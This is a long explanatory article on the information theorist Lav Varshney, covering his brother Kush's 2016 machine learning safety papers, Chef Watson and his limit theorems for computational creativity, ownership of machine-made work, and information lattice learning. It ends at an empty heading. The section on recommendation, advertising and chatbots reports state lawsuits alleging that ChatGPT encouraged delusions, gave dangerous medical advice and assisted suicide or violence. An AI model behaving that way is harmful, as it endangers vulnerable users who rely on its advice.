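# Lav Varshney on AI safety, computational creativity and AI policy

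## Who Lav Varshney is, and what the 2016 machine learning safety papers say

Lav R. Varshney is an information theorist who works on artificial intelligence and directs the AI Innovation Institute at Stony Brook University in New York. Information theory is the mathematics of compressing and transmitting messages. He earned his bachelor's degree at Cornell and his master's and doctorate at MIT. At IBM Research he helped build Chef Watson, a program that invents recipes, and he then joined the engineering faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He was also a principal research scientist at Salesforce Research. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Varshney Named Inaugural Director of Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute* (2025), his team there was the first to release a billion-parameter large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce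 text) for others to download. He spent 2022–23 on the staff of the White House National Security Council and moved to Stony Brook in August 2025. His official biography, Stony Brook University's *Lav R. Varshney*, also lists appointments at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

Lav Varshney's twin brother, Kush, wrote two papers from 2016 that defined safety for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. The papers are easy to mistake for Lav's. Kush wrote one of them with a co-author.

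### Authorship of the 2016 papers

Kush R. Varshney of IBM Research wrote *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) alone, for a February workshop in La Jolla, California. He and Homa Alemzadeh then expanded it into *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which the journal *Big Data* published in September 2017. Kush's bibliography, *Publications and Patents*, doesn't list Lav as a coauthor on either paper.

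The mistake is understandable because the brothers share a surname and a middle initial, and both went from Cornell to MIT to IBM's Watson Research Center. Kush credits "my twin brother Lav" with much of his success in an interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021). They have also published together since at least 2008, on subjects from statistical decision-making to cancelling odours. Alemzadeh's doctorate could also wrongly suggest a link to Lav, since she finished it at Illinois in 2016, while he was teaching there. Her doctoral work on the resilience of medical systems that combine software with physical machinery supplied the longer paper's material on surgical robots.

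### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers mostly define safety separately for each product, with rules such as a ban on lead paint on toys or a limit on how sharply a road can curve. Machine learning had no such rules in 2016, so Kush wanted a definition that did not depend on the product. He took one from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who had compared safety principles across engineering. They define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harms.

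An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost, as society measures it, exceeds some threshold. Kush gave a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, in which he said that a wrong movie recommendation probably falls below that threshold. Risk is the expected cost of outcomes whose probabilities are known. If one operation in a thousand causes an injury that costs $200,000, the risk is $200 per operation. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Some decision theorists reject the distinction because they think a rational person can put a probability on anything. Kush acknowledges the objection but keeps the distinction because harms so often occur in conditions nobody foresaw.

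The definition matters for machine learning because the field's standard training method deals with only half of it. Suppose a model $h$ takes a person's features $X$, such as income and age, and predicts a label $Y$, such as whether the person will repay a loan. A loss function $L$ scores how far the prediction is from the truth. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]=\int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\,f_{X,Y}(x,y)\,dy\,dx$$

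Here $f_{X,Y}$ gives the probability density of each combination of features and label. Nobody knows that function in practice. Engineers have $m$ training examples instead, and they choose the model with the lowest average loss on those:

$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization. With enough examples from the right distribution, the average loss approaches the true risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh say the method automatically reduces the probability of expected harms, which few other branches of engineering can do. They also identify three cases where it gives no protection.

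The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will be used on. Statisticians can correct for a shift they understand, but sometimes nobody can find out which distribution the examples came from. Even examples from the right distribution may leave large regions empty, because some combinations of features are rare. In those regions the model's predictions depend entirely on assumptions built into its form. A deployed model may also make too few predictions for its observed error rate to be close to its expected rate. If a model errs on average once in a hundred cases, its error rate over a million cases will be very close to 1%. Over twenty patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, and a single error makes the rate 5%.

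That last gap is not epistemic uncertainty as the paper defines it. A run of bad luck in twenty patients is a good reason to distrust averages, but it is ordinary chance and would occur even if the engineers knew every probability exactly.

The loss function also creates a mismatch, because it measures prediction error but not how the error affects people. In the 2018 talk, Kush gave the example of a spam filter, which a standard loss function penalizes equally for losing an urgent message from the user's boss and for losing a trivial one.

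### Four strategies

Möller and Hansson had sorted the methods of safety engineering into four kinds, and both 2016 papers discuss possible counterparts of each in machine learning.

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen needs no apparatus to prevent the gas from igniting. For machine learning, the papers recommend models that people can read and input features that have a causal connection to the outcome. Someone who sees that a model relies on a quirk of the data can remove that quirk from the model. Explaining an opaque model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. These choices may reduce accuracy on standard tests, which Varshney accepts in exchange for less uncertainty.

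The airship comparison makes this strategy look slightly better than it is. Leaving out hydrogen removes the hazard whether or not anyone is paying attention, but a readable model becomes safer only when a person reads it, recognises the bad pattern and deletes it, so its safety depends on the reader's competence.

A boiler wall thicker than its load requires is a safety reserve. The counterpart in machine learning starts by giving the unknown a symbol, $\theta$, which might stand for the true mix of healthy and sick patients in a hospital the model has never seen. Let $R^*(\theta)$ be the lowest risk that any model could reach if engineers knew $\theta$. They then pick the model $h$ that keeps the worst-case ratio small:

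$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

They can use the difference between the two risks instead of the ratio. Either way, the model performs somewhat worse in the expected conditions so that it doesn't fail badly in others. This protects only against possibilities that someone thought to include in $\theta$.

Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as a train does when the driver lets go of a dead man's switch. Similarly, a classifier can decline to predict and pass the case to a person. It usually does this when a case is close to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Both papers warn against relying on this distance. In a region with no training data, the boundary's position is a guess, so a case far from it can look certain without good reason. Both papers recommend sending every rare combination of features to a person. That works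 for loans and diagnoses, but a car that must react in milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable manner.

Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the core design. Kush's main example for machine learning is open data. Publishing source code lets outsiders look for hazards, but a trained model's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its code, so auditors need both.

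A project inside IBM involved several of these at once. Kush and his colleagues had to use personnel and pay records to predict which employees would resign within six months, so that managers could offer raises to the people likely to go. The data had three defects. The team labelled everyone still at the company as a non-resigner, although some were about to leave. Some of the most predictive features came from contracts that bound employees to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company, a pattern that would not continue. The data also included one-of-a-kind cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion.

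The team insisted on decision trees that it could convert into readable rules, and it discovered the contract quirk by reading them. This is inherently safe design, but it depends on a person reading the rules. Causality also mattered, because a raise keeps someone only if pay is a cause of leaving. Cases like the Australian employee went to manual inspection, which is safe fail. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe no remedy for the mislabelled employees and don't report how many bad decisions the precautions prevented. The case therefore shows that engineers can apply the strategies, but not how much the strategies help.

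### The fairness limit

The papers treat fairness as another safety reserve: the risk of harm to members of a protected group, such as a racial minority, should not exceed everyone else's by more than a set factor. Varshney and Alemzadeh adapt the "four-fifths rule" from the study of discrimination and set the factor at 5/4. Write $\mathcal{X}_p$ for the protected group and $\mathcal{X}_u$ for the unprotected, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for everyone else. Their condition, with its integrals rewritten as averages, is then:

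$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(X,h(X),Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{X\in\mathcal{X}_p\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[L(X,h(X),Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{X\in\mathcal{X}_u\}\big]}\le\frac{5}{4}$$

As printed, this does not do what they want. Each average is taken over the whole population, so it measures a group's total contribution to harm, and a small group contributes little however high the risk to each member. Suppose 10% of people are in the protected group and face a 30% risk of harm, while the other 90% face a 10% risk. The ratio is (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.33. This is far below 1.25, so the model passes, even though people in the protected group face three times the risk of everyone else. An even-handed model can also fail. If the protected group makes up 60% of the population and everyone faces the same 10% risk, the ratio is 0.06/0.04, or 1.5.

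Dividing each average by the group's share of the population fixes the formula, because it turns totals into risks per person. The first example then gives 0.3/0.1 = 3 and fails, and the second gives 1 and passes. Kush probably meant this from the start, since in the 2018 talk he described the reserve as a ratio of "conditional risks", meaning risks within each group. The formula had already needed one correction, because the February version set a minimum of 4/5 for the ratio. A minimum suits benefits such as job offers, but harms need a maximum.

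A loan project in rural India shows why the authors wanted such a limit. Lenders were deciding who should get credit for solar panels, and applicants' surnames improved the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points. In that region, a surname indicates religion and caste. Dropping surnames would not have been enough, because other features may carry the same information. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend a margin on the results for each group.

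### Recommendation, advertising and chatbots

Kush thinks not every application needs all this. The February paper divides machine learning into Type A, where predictions support consequential decisions such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, and Type B, where the stakes are low and the scale is large. The longer paper calls most Type B applications "data products" and gives web advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering as examples. It excludes them from safety because their errors do people little harm, and because their makers have billions of data points and can test versions against each other on millions of users, so not much epistemic uncertainty remains.

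Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a difficult case in which an advertising system shows someone a low-paid job instead of a better one, which could leave that person worse off years later. They decline to call this a safety issue because the consequence is delayed and hypothetical.

Neither word belongs in the definition they started from. Risk is an expected cost, so every hazard is hypothetical until it happens, and a dust that causes lung disease after twenty years is a safety matter in any factory. The authors require costs to be "immediate" only when they turn from safety in general to machine learning. Their argument from scale is not much stronger. A company with data on billions of clicks learns a great deal about clicks but very little about its users' debts or state of mind a year later. This uncertainty is epistemic, because someone could gather the missing knowledge but has not.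 Scale also multiplies rare harms. A severe outcome for one user in ten million will not show up in any average, but it affects a hundred people among a billion users.

The exclusion has some merit. A threshold low enough to include every bad recommendation would serve no purpose, and the four strategies reduce accuracy and require labour. Minimizing average error is enough for the February paper's own examples, such as choosing the compression level of a video stream.

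Chatbots are a harder case for the 2016 categories. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A chatbot that gives personal advice differs from a spam filter, but it is still an informational product with an enormous number of users, and a developer using the 2016 categories could easily have classified it as a data product.

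If the allegations are even partly true, the definition already covers them, because death and serious injury exceed any plausible threshold and nobody knew the probabilities beforehand. Its application is outdated, particularly the assumption that a system that only supplies information at scale does little harm.

Still, the definition's threshold for harm is hard to apply to some current uses of "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current usage with an older engineering sense of the word, which covered harm to health, property and the environment. They find that it has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They take no side on whether this is progress. The 2016 definition can easily cover the new kinds because it restricts the size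 of a harm but not its type, and the fairness limit is already a step in that direction. Milder harms count only if society lowers the threshold, and Kush's papers offer no general method for setting it.

### Later versions of the definition

Kush has since worked on both the measurement of safety and the question of who sets its terms. He is one of the authors of Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who put numbers on the claim that readable models are safer. They take a reference model $f_0$ that experts already trust, such as an established credit score, and search for the input on which a new model $f$ departs from it most:

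$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}}D(f(x),f_0(x))$$

$D$ measures the gap between the two outputs, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model could receive, including very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The method therefore searches regions where training data are missing. For two decision trees the search is exact and quick, because each tree divides the input space into blocks with one answer per block, and only overlapping blocks need to be compared. For large collections of trees the paper gives upper and lower bounds, and it leaves methods tailored to neural networks for later work. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it may be harmless, since the new model may capture a real pattern that the old one missed.

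Kush told ACM ByteCast (2023), a computing podcast, that language models had begun to come with built-in limits, which reflected what the engineers at each company thought was bad. He wanted ways for communities, companies and lawmakers to supply their own rules. In the 2016 papers' terms, he was asking who decides which outcomes are severe enough to count as harms.

Lav joined this line of work in 2023 with *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, a two-page paper he wrote with his brother Kush. It applies the definition to systems that produce text and images, and treats safety as a constraint that reduces the number of good and novel things such a system can make. Its list of possible harms includes "quality-of-service" failures, which the 2016 papers had set aside as too minor, so Kush had by then broadened what he counted as a safety harm.

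The two returned to the subject in September 2025, when Lav interviewed Kush for a podcast of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to the episode notes, IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Kush distinguished trustworthy AI from AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI, and discussed the shift to generative models and to agents that act on a user's behalf. He had explained trustworthy AI at more length in 2023, when he said that a trustworthy system, like a trustworthy carpenter, is competent, reliable, able to communicate and working for more than its own ends.

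## Computational creativity: Chef Watson, the limits of novelty, and ownership

Lav Varshney helped build Chef Watson and then developed the theory behind the trade-off between safety and creativity that the Varshney brothers described in 2023. The theory belongs to computational creativity, the branch of AI that builds systems whose products people judge to be new and good. He defines creativity as "things that are both novel, and of high quality in their domain", as quoted in the University of Illinois' *Lav Varshney featured in 2017 World Science Festival*.

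*A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), which Varshney wrote with Pinel, Kush and three others, uses a longer definition from psychology. It defines creativity as generating a product that a suitably knowledgeable social group judges to be novel and also appropriate, useful or valuable. Because the standard is social, a dish that is new only to its cook doesn't count, and a program can't establish that its own work is creative. Researchers usually ask two or more experts to rate a work and average the scores. The team rules out novices as judges because, unlike experts, they don't tend to agree with one another.

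### From recipe data to a ranked list

Older creative programs could produce ideas but couldn't sort them. AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, made 150 pictures a night, and Cohen looked through them all to choose five to print. The IBM team wanted software to do most of that sorting. They could not simply train a model on ratings of finished dishes, because they wanted dishes nobody had cooked. Chef Watson therefore scores the parts of a dish and combines those scores into a prediction for the whole.

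Software split the instructions in 25,000 example recipes from the website Wikia into ingredients, tools and steps. Wikipedia provided information on the typical ingredients of regional cuisines. Chemical databases listed the flavor compounds in each ingredient, sometimes hundreds of them, and smell experiments showed how pleasant people find particular compounds.

A person first chooses a key ingredient, one or more regional cuisines and a type of dish, such as soup or quiche. The program then generates thousands or millions of ingredient lists, for example by mutating and recombining existing recipes. The possibilities for a given dish and region can exceed $10^{24}$, so even millions of lists are a tiny sample. The program ranks the lists by novelty, predicted pleasantness and how well the ingredients pair. A person makes the final choice, usually from the top ten, and the program works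 out proportions and cooking steps.

The team used a linear regression, fitted to 70 rated observations, to predict a compound's pleasantness from a few chemical properties, such as its number of heavy atoms. They then assumed that a mixture's pleasantness is roughly a weighted sum of the pleasantness of its parts, and used this to score each ingredient and then the dish.

This is a weak basis for predicting flavor. A weighted sum can't show when two pleasant smells clash, and the score leaves out taste, texture and temperature, which the same paper lists as parts of flavor. The paper accepts these gaps because a model of everything that affects flavor would be unmanageable. The cook can also reject a bad combination at the end, so the score only has to produce a good shortlist.

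### Bayesian surprise

The novelty score is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts an observer's beliefs. Let $p(M)$ be the probability that the observer gives to each known artifact $M$ before seeing a new artifact $A$, and $p(M|A)$ the probability afterwards. The surprise is the divergence between the two:

$$D\big(p(M|A)\,\|\,p(M)\big)=\int p(M|A)\,\log\frac{p(M|A)}{p(M)}\,dM$$

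As an illustration, suppose a diner thinks a restaurant equally likely to follow either of two styles of cooking, and the first dish moves those beliefs from 50/50 to 90/10. With logarithms to base 2, the surprise is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

A dish that left the diner's beliefs at 50/50 would score zero, however rare its ingredients. A shift the other way, from 90/10 to 50/50, would score about 0.74 bits, because it undoes a confident belief. The score also depends on the diner, so a dish that surprises someone in Ohio may be ordinary to someone in Oaxaca.

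### The evidence that it worked

Varshney and colleagues report their results in one short paragraph. Judges rated some of the system's recipes, including a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than recipes in online collections. The procedure was similar to the expert ratings described above. Professional chefs also told the team that the system helped them explore new ideas.

The paper gives no scores and no number of judges or dishes. It doesn't report whether the surprise score predicted how surprised diners were, or whether the pleasantness score predicted how much they enjoyed the food. Ordinary online recipes are also an easier comparison than new dishes by chefs working without the program would have been. And because a person makes the final choice in the normal workflow, good ratings for a finished dish can't show how much the program contributed.

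### The limit theorems

In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), Lav Varshney asked whether there is a limit to how new and how good creative work can be. He restricted the question to combinatorial creativity, which makes new things by combining existing elements, as a recipe combines ingredients. His model requires an inspiration set, the works that already exist in a field, and a function that scores quality. It defines novelty as the Bayesian surprise of adding the new work to the set.

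In simplified form, let $s(a)$ be the novelty of a work $a$ and $q(a)$ its quality, and treat a creative system as a probability distribution $p$ over the works it might produce. The most novelty it can reach while keeping average quality at or above $Q$ is

$$N(Q)=\max_{p:\;\mathbb{E}_p[q(A)]\ge Q}\;\mathbb{E}_p[s(A)]$$

Suppose a cook has two recipes, a safe one with quality 9 and novelty 1, and a wild one with quality 3 and novelty 5. If average quality must be at least 6, the cook can serve each half the time and reach an average novelty of 3. If average quality must be at least 8, the cook has to serve the safe recipe five times out of six, and average novelty falls to about 1.7.

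The maximum possible novelty can't rise as the quality requirement tightens, because there are fewer options to choose from. Varshney found that the curve relating maximum novelty to required quality depends directly on the maturity of the field. For example, if there are ten recipes and one is a soup, adding another soup raises the share of soups from 10% to 18%, and the surprise is about 0.044 bits. If there are a thousand recipes and a hundred are soups, the surprise from adding one more soup is nearly 7,000 times smaller. This simple calculation fails for an entirely new kind of dish, because the formula divides by the dish's earlier share, which was zero. The Chef Watson team had already called the handling of such unseen elements critical.

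The result resembles one of Claude Shannon's limits on communication. Shannon's capacity-cost function gives the most information that a channel can carry when the sender has a fixed average budget, for instance of power:

$$C(B)=\max_{p:\;\mathbb{E}_p[b(X)]\le B}\;I(X;Y)$$

Here $b(X)$ is the cost of sending the signal $X$, $B$ is the budget, and $I(X;Y)$ is the information that the received signal $Y$ carries about $X$. This information is an average Bayesian surprise. It measures how far, on average, $Y$ shifts the receiver's beliefs about $X$.

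The comparison is weaker in practice because engineers can measure a channel's noise and calculate its capacity, but nobody has an agreed quality function for poems. Varshney extended the theorem to audiences with varied tastes and to quality functions estimated from samples, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The University of Illinois describes whether real systems come close to the limit as a separate question in his research project.

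In 2020 he added intentionality, roughly the requirement that a work carry out an intention. In Varshney and Varshney's summary, any such constraint shrinks the range of achievable novelty and quality, and their safety argument uses the same reasoning. They also note that people are often more creative under constraints, which they attribute to limited computation. An ideal system that can weigh every option only loses when some are removed, but a person who can't search them all may search better in a smaller space.

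Generative models aren't ideal searchers either, so a safety rule that keeps a model away from a large region of bad outputs could improve its work without contradicting the theorem.

### Do the assumptions fit today's models?

Varshney and his brother treat modern generative AI as "implicitly or explicitly" combinatorial. Its inspiration set is harder to identify than Chef Watson's, which was what an observer already knew. Researchers who study language models often use the training data instead. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* scores a text by the harmonic mean of its quality and the share of its word sequences that never occurred in training. However, a sentence that is absent from the training data can still seem stale to every reader.

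*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) still uses the two-part definition of creativity. It multiplies novelty by quality, so doing well on unusual tasks raises a model's score more than doing well on common ones.

In *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), Schapiro, Gladstone, Lav Varshney and colleagues looked for the trade-off between novelty and utility in small language models. They built a network of concepts joined by labelled links and trained models on the individual links. They asked each model for a path between two concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. Longer paths with rarer labels counted as more novel. A path that broke any rule had zero utility, and a valid path had more utility when the task set more rules. At all three sizes tested, about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, novelty tended to fall as the number of rules rose, and larger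 models had no better trade-off.

The authors suggest that this explains why language models propose novel research ideas that turn out to be impractical, and they doubt the long-term creative potential of current designs. Their evidence can't support so broad a doubt because, as they acknowledge, the data were synthetic and modern models are far larger. Their own models' overall creativity scores also rose with size and training, and a trade-off between two qualities can persist even as both improve.

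Ratings of language-model answers show a similar pattern. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's weights to make its ideas less conventional. On a test that asks for alternative uses of objects, originality and usefulness had a correlation of −0.49 in the unadjusted model's answers. The method reduced usefulness, and the researchers cite Varshney's theorem to argue that this was an expected by-product. That follows only if the model was already at the theorem's limit, because below it a better method could improve both originality and usefulness. Their combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

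The most doubtful assumption is the fixed set of elements, because some great discoveries changed the rules of their field. Varshney and two Illinois co-authors addressed this in *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025), which won the Best Short Paper Award at the 2025 International Conference on Computational Creativity, according to University of Illinois' *Publications*. The paper represents a science as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it needs. Axioms are statements that depend on no others. A statement's transformative potential is the number of other statements that depend on it.

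They prove that the statement with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Any rule $R$ depends on some other statement $u$, so $R$ and everything that depends on it also depend on $u$, which gives $u$ at least one more dependent than $R$. Their examples include relativity, where new axioms about space and time forced physicists to replace the momentum formula $p=mv$ with $p=mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$.

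The proof is sound, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions. It measures how much a change might disturb, but doesn't show whether the new axiom is true or how anyone would find it. The paper suggests that the theory best suits formal subjects such as mathematics, and proposes pairing it with language models that would search for changes to the network.

### Who should own machine-made work

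Varshney and Deepak Somaya, a business and law scholar at Illinois, open their 2020 essay *Ownership Dilemmas in an Age of Creative Machines*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, with a dispute over a computer-generated portrait. Christie's had sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $350,000 on behalf of the French art collective Obvious, and the programmer Robbie Barrat then claimed that the group had used his algorithm. Varshney and Somaya set aside whether a machine deserves rights and focus on how exclusive rights affect incentives. Such rights reward people for creating things but make it harder for others to build on them.

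They consider three answers to the question of who should own the work. The rights could go to the person who used the machine, as they would if the machine were a pencil. This suits cases where the user contributes a lot, as expert chefs did when they improved Chef Watson's recipes. Alternatively, nobody could own the work, which suits machines that run with little help and fields such as fashion and cooking, where people innovate without much legal protection. Finally, the machine's developer could own a share, perhaps alongside the user. That would pay for better machines in fields where money is the main motive.

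Matching the rule to the field makes economic sense but would be hard to administer. Varshney and Somaya admit that companies would lobby for whichever rule paid them best. Users would also have reason to exaggerate their part in the work, and courts would struggle to check their claims.

Somaya and Varshney's earlier paper, *Embodiment, Anthropomorphism, and Intellectual Property Rights for AI Creations* (2018), adds a psychological argument. They cite research in which giving a robot a personal name changed how people perceived and treated it, and studies in which a physical body strengthened the sense of social presence. Chef Watson was once called Blue Chef, and IBM's work on it ranged from a cookbook to a version inside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Somaya and Varshney suggest that people will see a faceless program as a tool whose user owns the results. A moderately humanlike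 machine may seem more like an independent creator with no legal rights, which would leave its work in the public domain. A machine that seemed almost fully human might get rights close to a person's.

They use this to advise developers of AI for industrial machinery to keep it hidden and nameless or make it very humanlike, while a cooking or comedy machine can safely have a moderate amount of personality. But the studies they cite measured social reactions, not views on ownership, so the dip in the middle is a conjecture. The advice is also hard to reconcile with their own economic argument, because the cost of developing a recipe program and the public's interest in reusing its recipes stay the same however humanlike the program is.

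The reforms proposed in the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay don't depend on that conjecture. One is a special right for machine-made work that would expire much sooner than US copyright, which can last 95 years. Another is a default licence that would let anyone reuse a protected work for a price that rises with the work's usefulness. The authors also want to limit contracts that give a machine's developer rights over whatever customers later create. All three reforms would make it less likely that an artist who blends hundreds of generated images needs hundreds of permissions.

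US law has since moved away from the first of these. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that nobody had made the case for a special right in AI-generated material. It also found that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author, although people can own what they write, arrange or modify themselves. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Work that a machine makes alone therefore has no copyright, which is the second of Varshney and Somaya's three answers. This rule applies in every field, including those where they thought developers needed a share.

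The essay mentions training data only in passing, as more images that an artist might have to license. Their use has since become a major legal dispute, and US trial courts reached different results in 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A default licence could pay authors without letting each one block a model, but someone would first have to work out how much each book's contribution is worth when a system is trained on millions of them.

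## Transparent models and human control

Varshney made his broadest claim for transparent AI in a 2024 podcast interview, Issues in Science and Technology's *Lav Varshney Connects AI Research, Executive Policy, and Public Service*. "White box AI, I feel, is the future for nearly all applications," he said, adding that in critical infrastructure "the safety comes from the openness". White-box AI is his term for systems whose working rules people can read, as opposed to black boxes that someone must explain afterwards.

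"Openness" could mean that people can read the rules a system follows, that outsiders can check its published code and data, or that users can steer it. A system can have one of these without the others. A lender can keep a readable scoring rule secret, and a developer can publish a neural network whose billions of numbers nobody can interpret. Chef Watson's users chose a cuisine and a key ingredient without needing to understand how the program scored recipes.

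### Information lattice learning

Varshney's main method for producing readable rules is information lattice learning, which he developed with Haizi Yu and James Evans of the University of Chicago. It is based on the idea that understanding is a matter of ignoring the right details. In an example from *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024), ignoring the pitches in a piece of sheet music leaves its rhythm.

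Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023), in *Information Lattice Learning*, explain the method with a loaded die. It lands on the numbers 1 to 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities are the signal, written $\xi$. An abstraction is a partition, which sorts the six numbers into groups that don't overlap and treats everything within a group as the same. A rule gives the total for each group $C$:

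$$r(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\xi(x)$$

Grouping the numbers into odd and even gives one rule, 0.6 for odd and 0.4 for even. Grouping them into 1–4 and 5–6 gives another, 0.7 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. This step from the signal down to a rule is called projection.

Some partitions are finer than others. Splitting the numbers 1–6 into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} is finer than splitting them into {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, because it only divides an existing group further. The odd–even split is neither finer nor coarser than either of these. A lattice records this ordering and also includes the partitions formed by combining others. Combining the odd–even split with {1,2,3,4} and {5,6} gives {1,3}, {2,4}, {5} and {6}, an abstraction that nobody specified by hand.

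Lifting works in reverse, reconstructing a signal from rules. Many different dice would satisfy both rules above, so the method picks the most even one, defined as the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. The result is about 0.21 each for 1 and 3, 0.14 each for 2 and 4, 0.18 for 5 and 0.12 for 6. The real die lands on 3 three times as often as on 1, but neither rule separates the two, so the reconstruction makes them equal. Both rules are readable and exactly true, but a gambler who relied on them would still miss that the die favors 3.

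Learning means finding a set of simple rules $R$ whose lifted signal, $\uparrow(R)$, is as close as possible to the real one:

$$\min_{R}\;\Delta(\uparrow(R),\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Ent}(r)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } r\in R$$

$\Delta$ measures the mismatch. $\mathrm{Ent}(r)$ is the rule's entropy, which is low when nearly everything falls into one or two groups. The user sets the limit $\varepsilon$, and raising it admits more complicated rules, so the user can see the explanation go from crude to detailed. The method starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one on which the reconstruction and the data disagree most. It also drops any rule that a finer rule in the set already implies. Yu and colleagues choose simplicity over accuracy when the two conflict.

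Even a die has 203 possible partitions, and the number grows faster than exponentially with the number of items. The program therefore builds only partitions that come from basic operations, such as sorting, subtraction, remainders, shifts and reflections. Each rule keeps a tag that records the operation behind it, which makes the rule readable. For example, taking the remainder after division by 12 puts every C on a piano in one group, every D in another, and so on.

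*Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning* (2026) expresses such rules in standard statistical terms, as constraints on the probabilities of groups of outcomes. That should make the method easier to compare with competing methods.

### Bach, compounds and handwritten digits

The main experiment used 370 Bach chorales, with each note represented only by its pitch and duration. Yu and colleagues compared the learned rules with 75 topics from a music theory review course at Illinois. They set aside seven topics that needed information missing from the data, such as accents. The method recovered 45 of the remaining 68, or 66%, including the rule that the soprano rarely goes below the lower voices and the way a dominant seventh chord resolves. Eighteen of the 23 misses concerned structure over longer stretches of music, such as changes of key and sonata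 form, and Yu and colleagues generously count these as "hinted" at.

O'Boyle (2023), in *(Re)discovering music theory*, reports Varshney's view that the algorithm can learn the rules of Western music without prior knowledge of music. That is mostly fair, since the program was given no information about octaves and 12 was only one of 18 divisors it could try. But people had already numbered the notes in equal steps, twelve to the octave, and sorted them into four voices, so the data already suited the method.

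Recovering known rules also doesn't show how many of the other rules a musician would find worthless. The researchers do describe some findings that interested music faculty, including a way to analyse harmony from the soprano down instead of from the bass up. A music professor in Canada had already taught that idea, so it is more useful as a check on the method than as a discovery.

The team tested whether people could understand the rules by giving 25 of the rules to 23 students in a joint computer science and music degree. Five students didn't do the assignment, and most of the other 18 could interpret most of the rules. The marking was lenient, since students could argue for extra keywords in the answer key after handing in their work. Every rule also contained at least one idea from standard theory, so the test is weaker evidence that people can understand unfamiliar rules, which are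 the ones that matter for discovery.

For the chemistry experiment, the team used two-element compounds from the Materials Project, a public database, limited to elements from hydrogen to calcium. With the same settings as for music, they found that elements in the first main group often combine with those in the seventh, as sodium does with chlorine. The pattern repeated every 8 elements, compared with every 12 notes in music. The main text gives much less detail about this experiment than about the music one, and reports neither the number of compounds nor how many known laws were recovered. One of the rules, that the second element is never argon, potassium or calcium, partly reflects the convention of writing metals first in a formula. A reader who didn't know that convention could mistake the rule for a law of chemistry.

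A third experiment combined the method with a simple classifier that labels a handwritten digit by finding the most similar example. The combination reached nearly 75% accuracy from one example of each digit and 90% from ten, and it beat a neural network designed for small datasets at every training-set size where the team could run both. This is good evidence that the method learns efficiently from little data. But ordinary neural networks are almost perfect when trained on all 60,000 images.

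### Kocree and Ensaras

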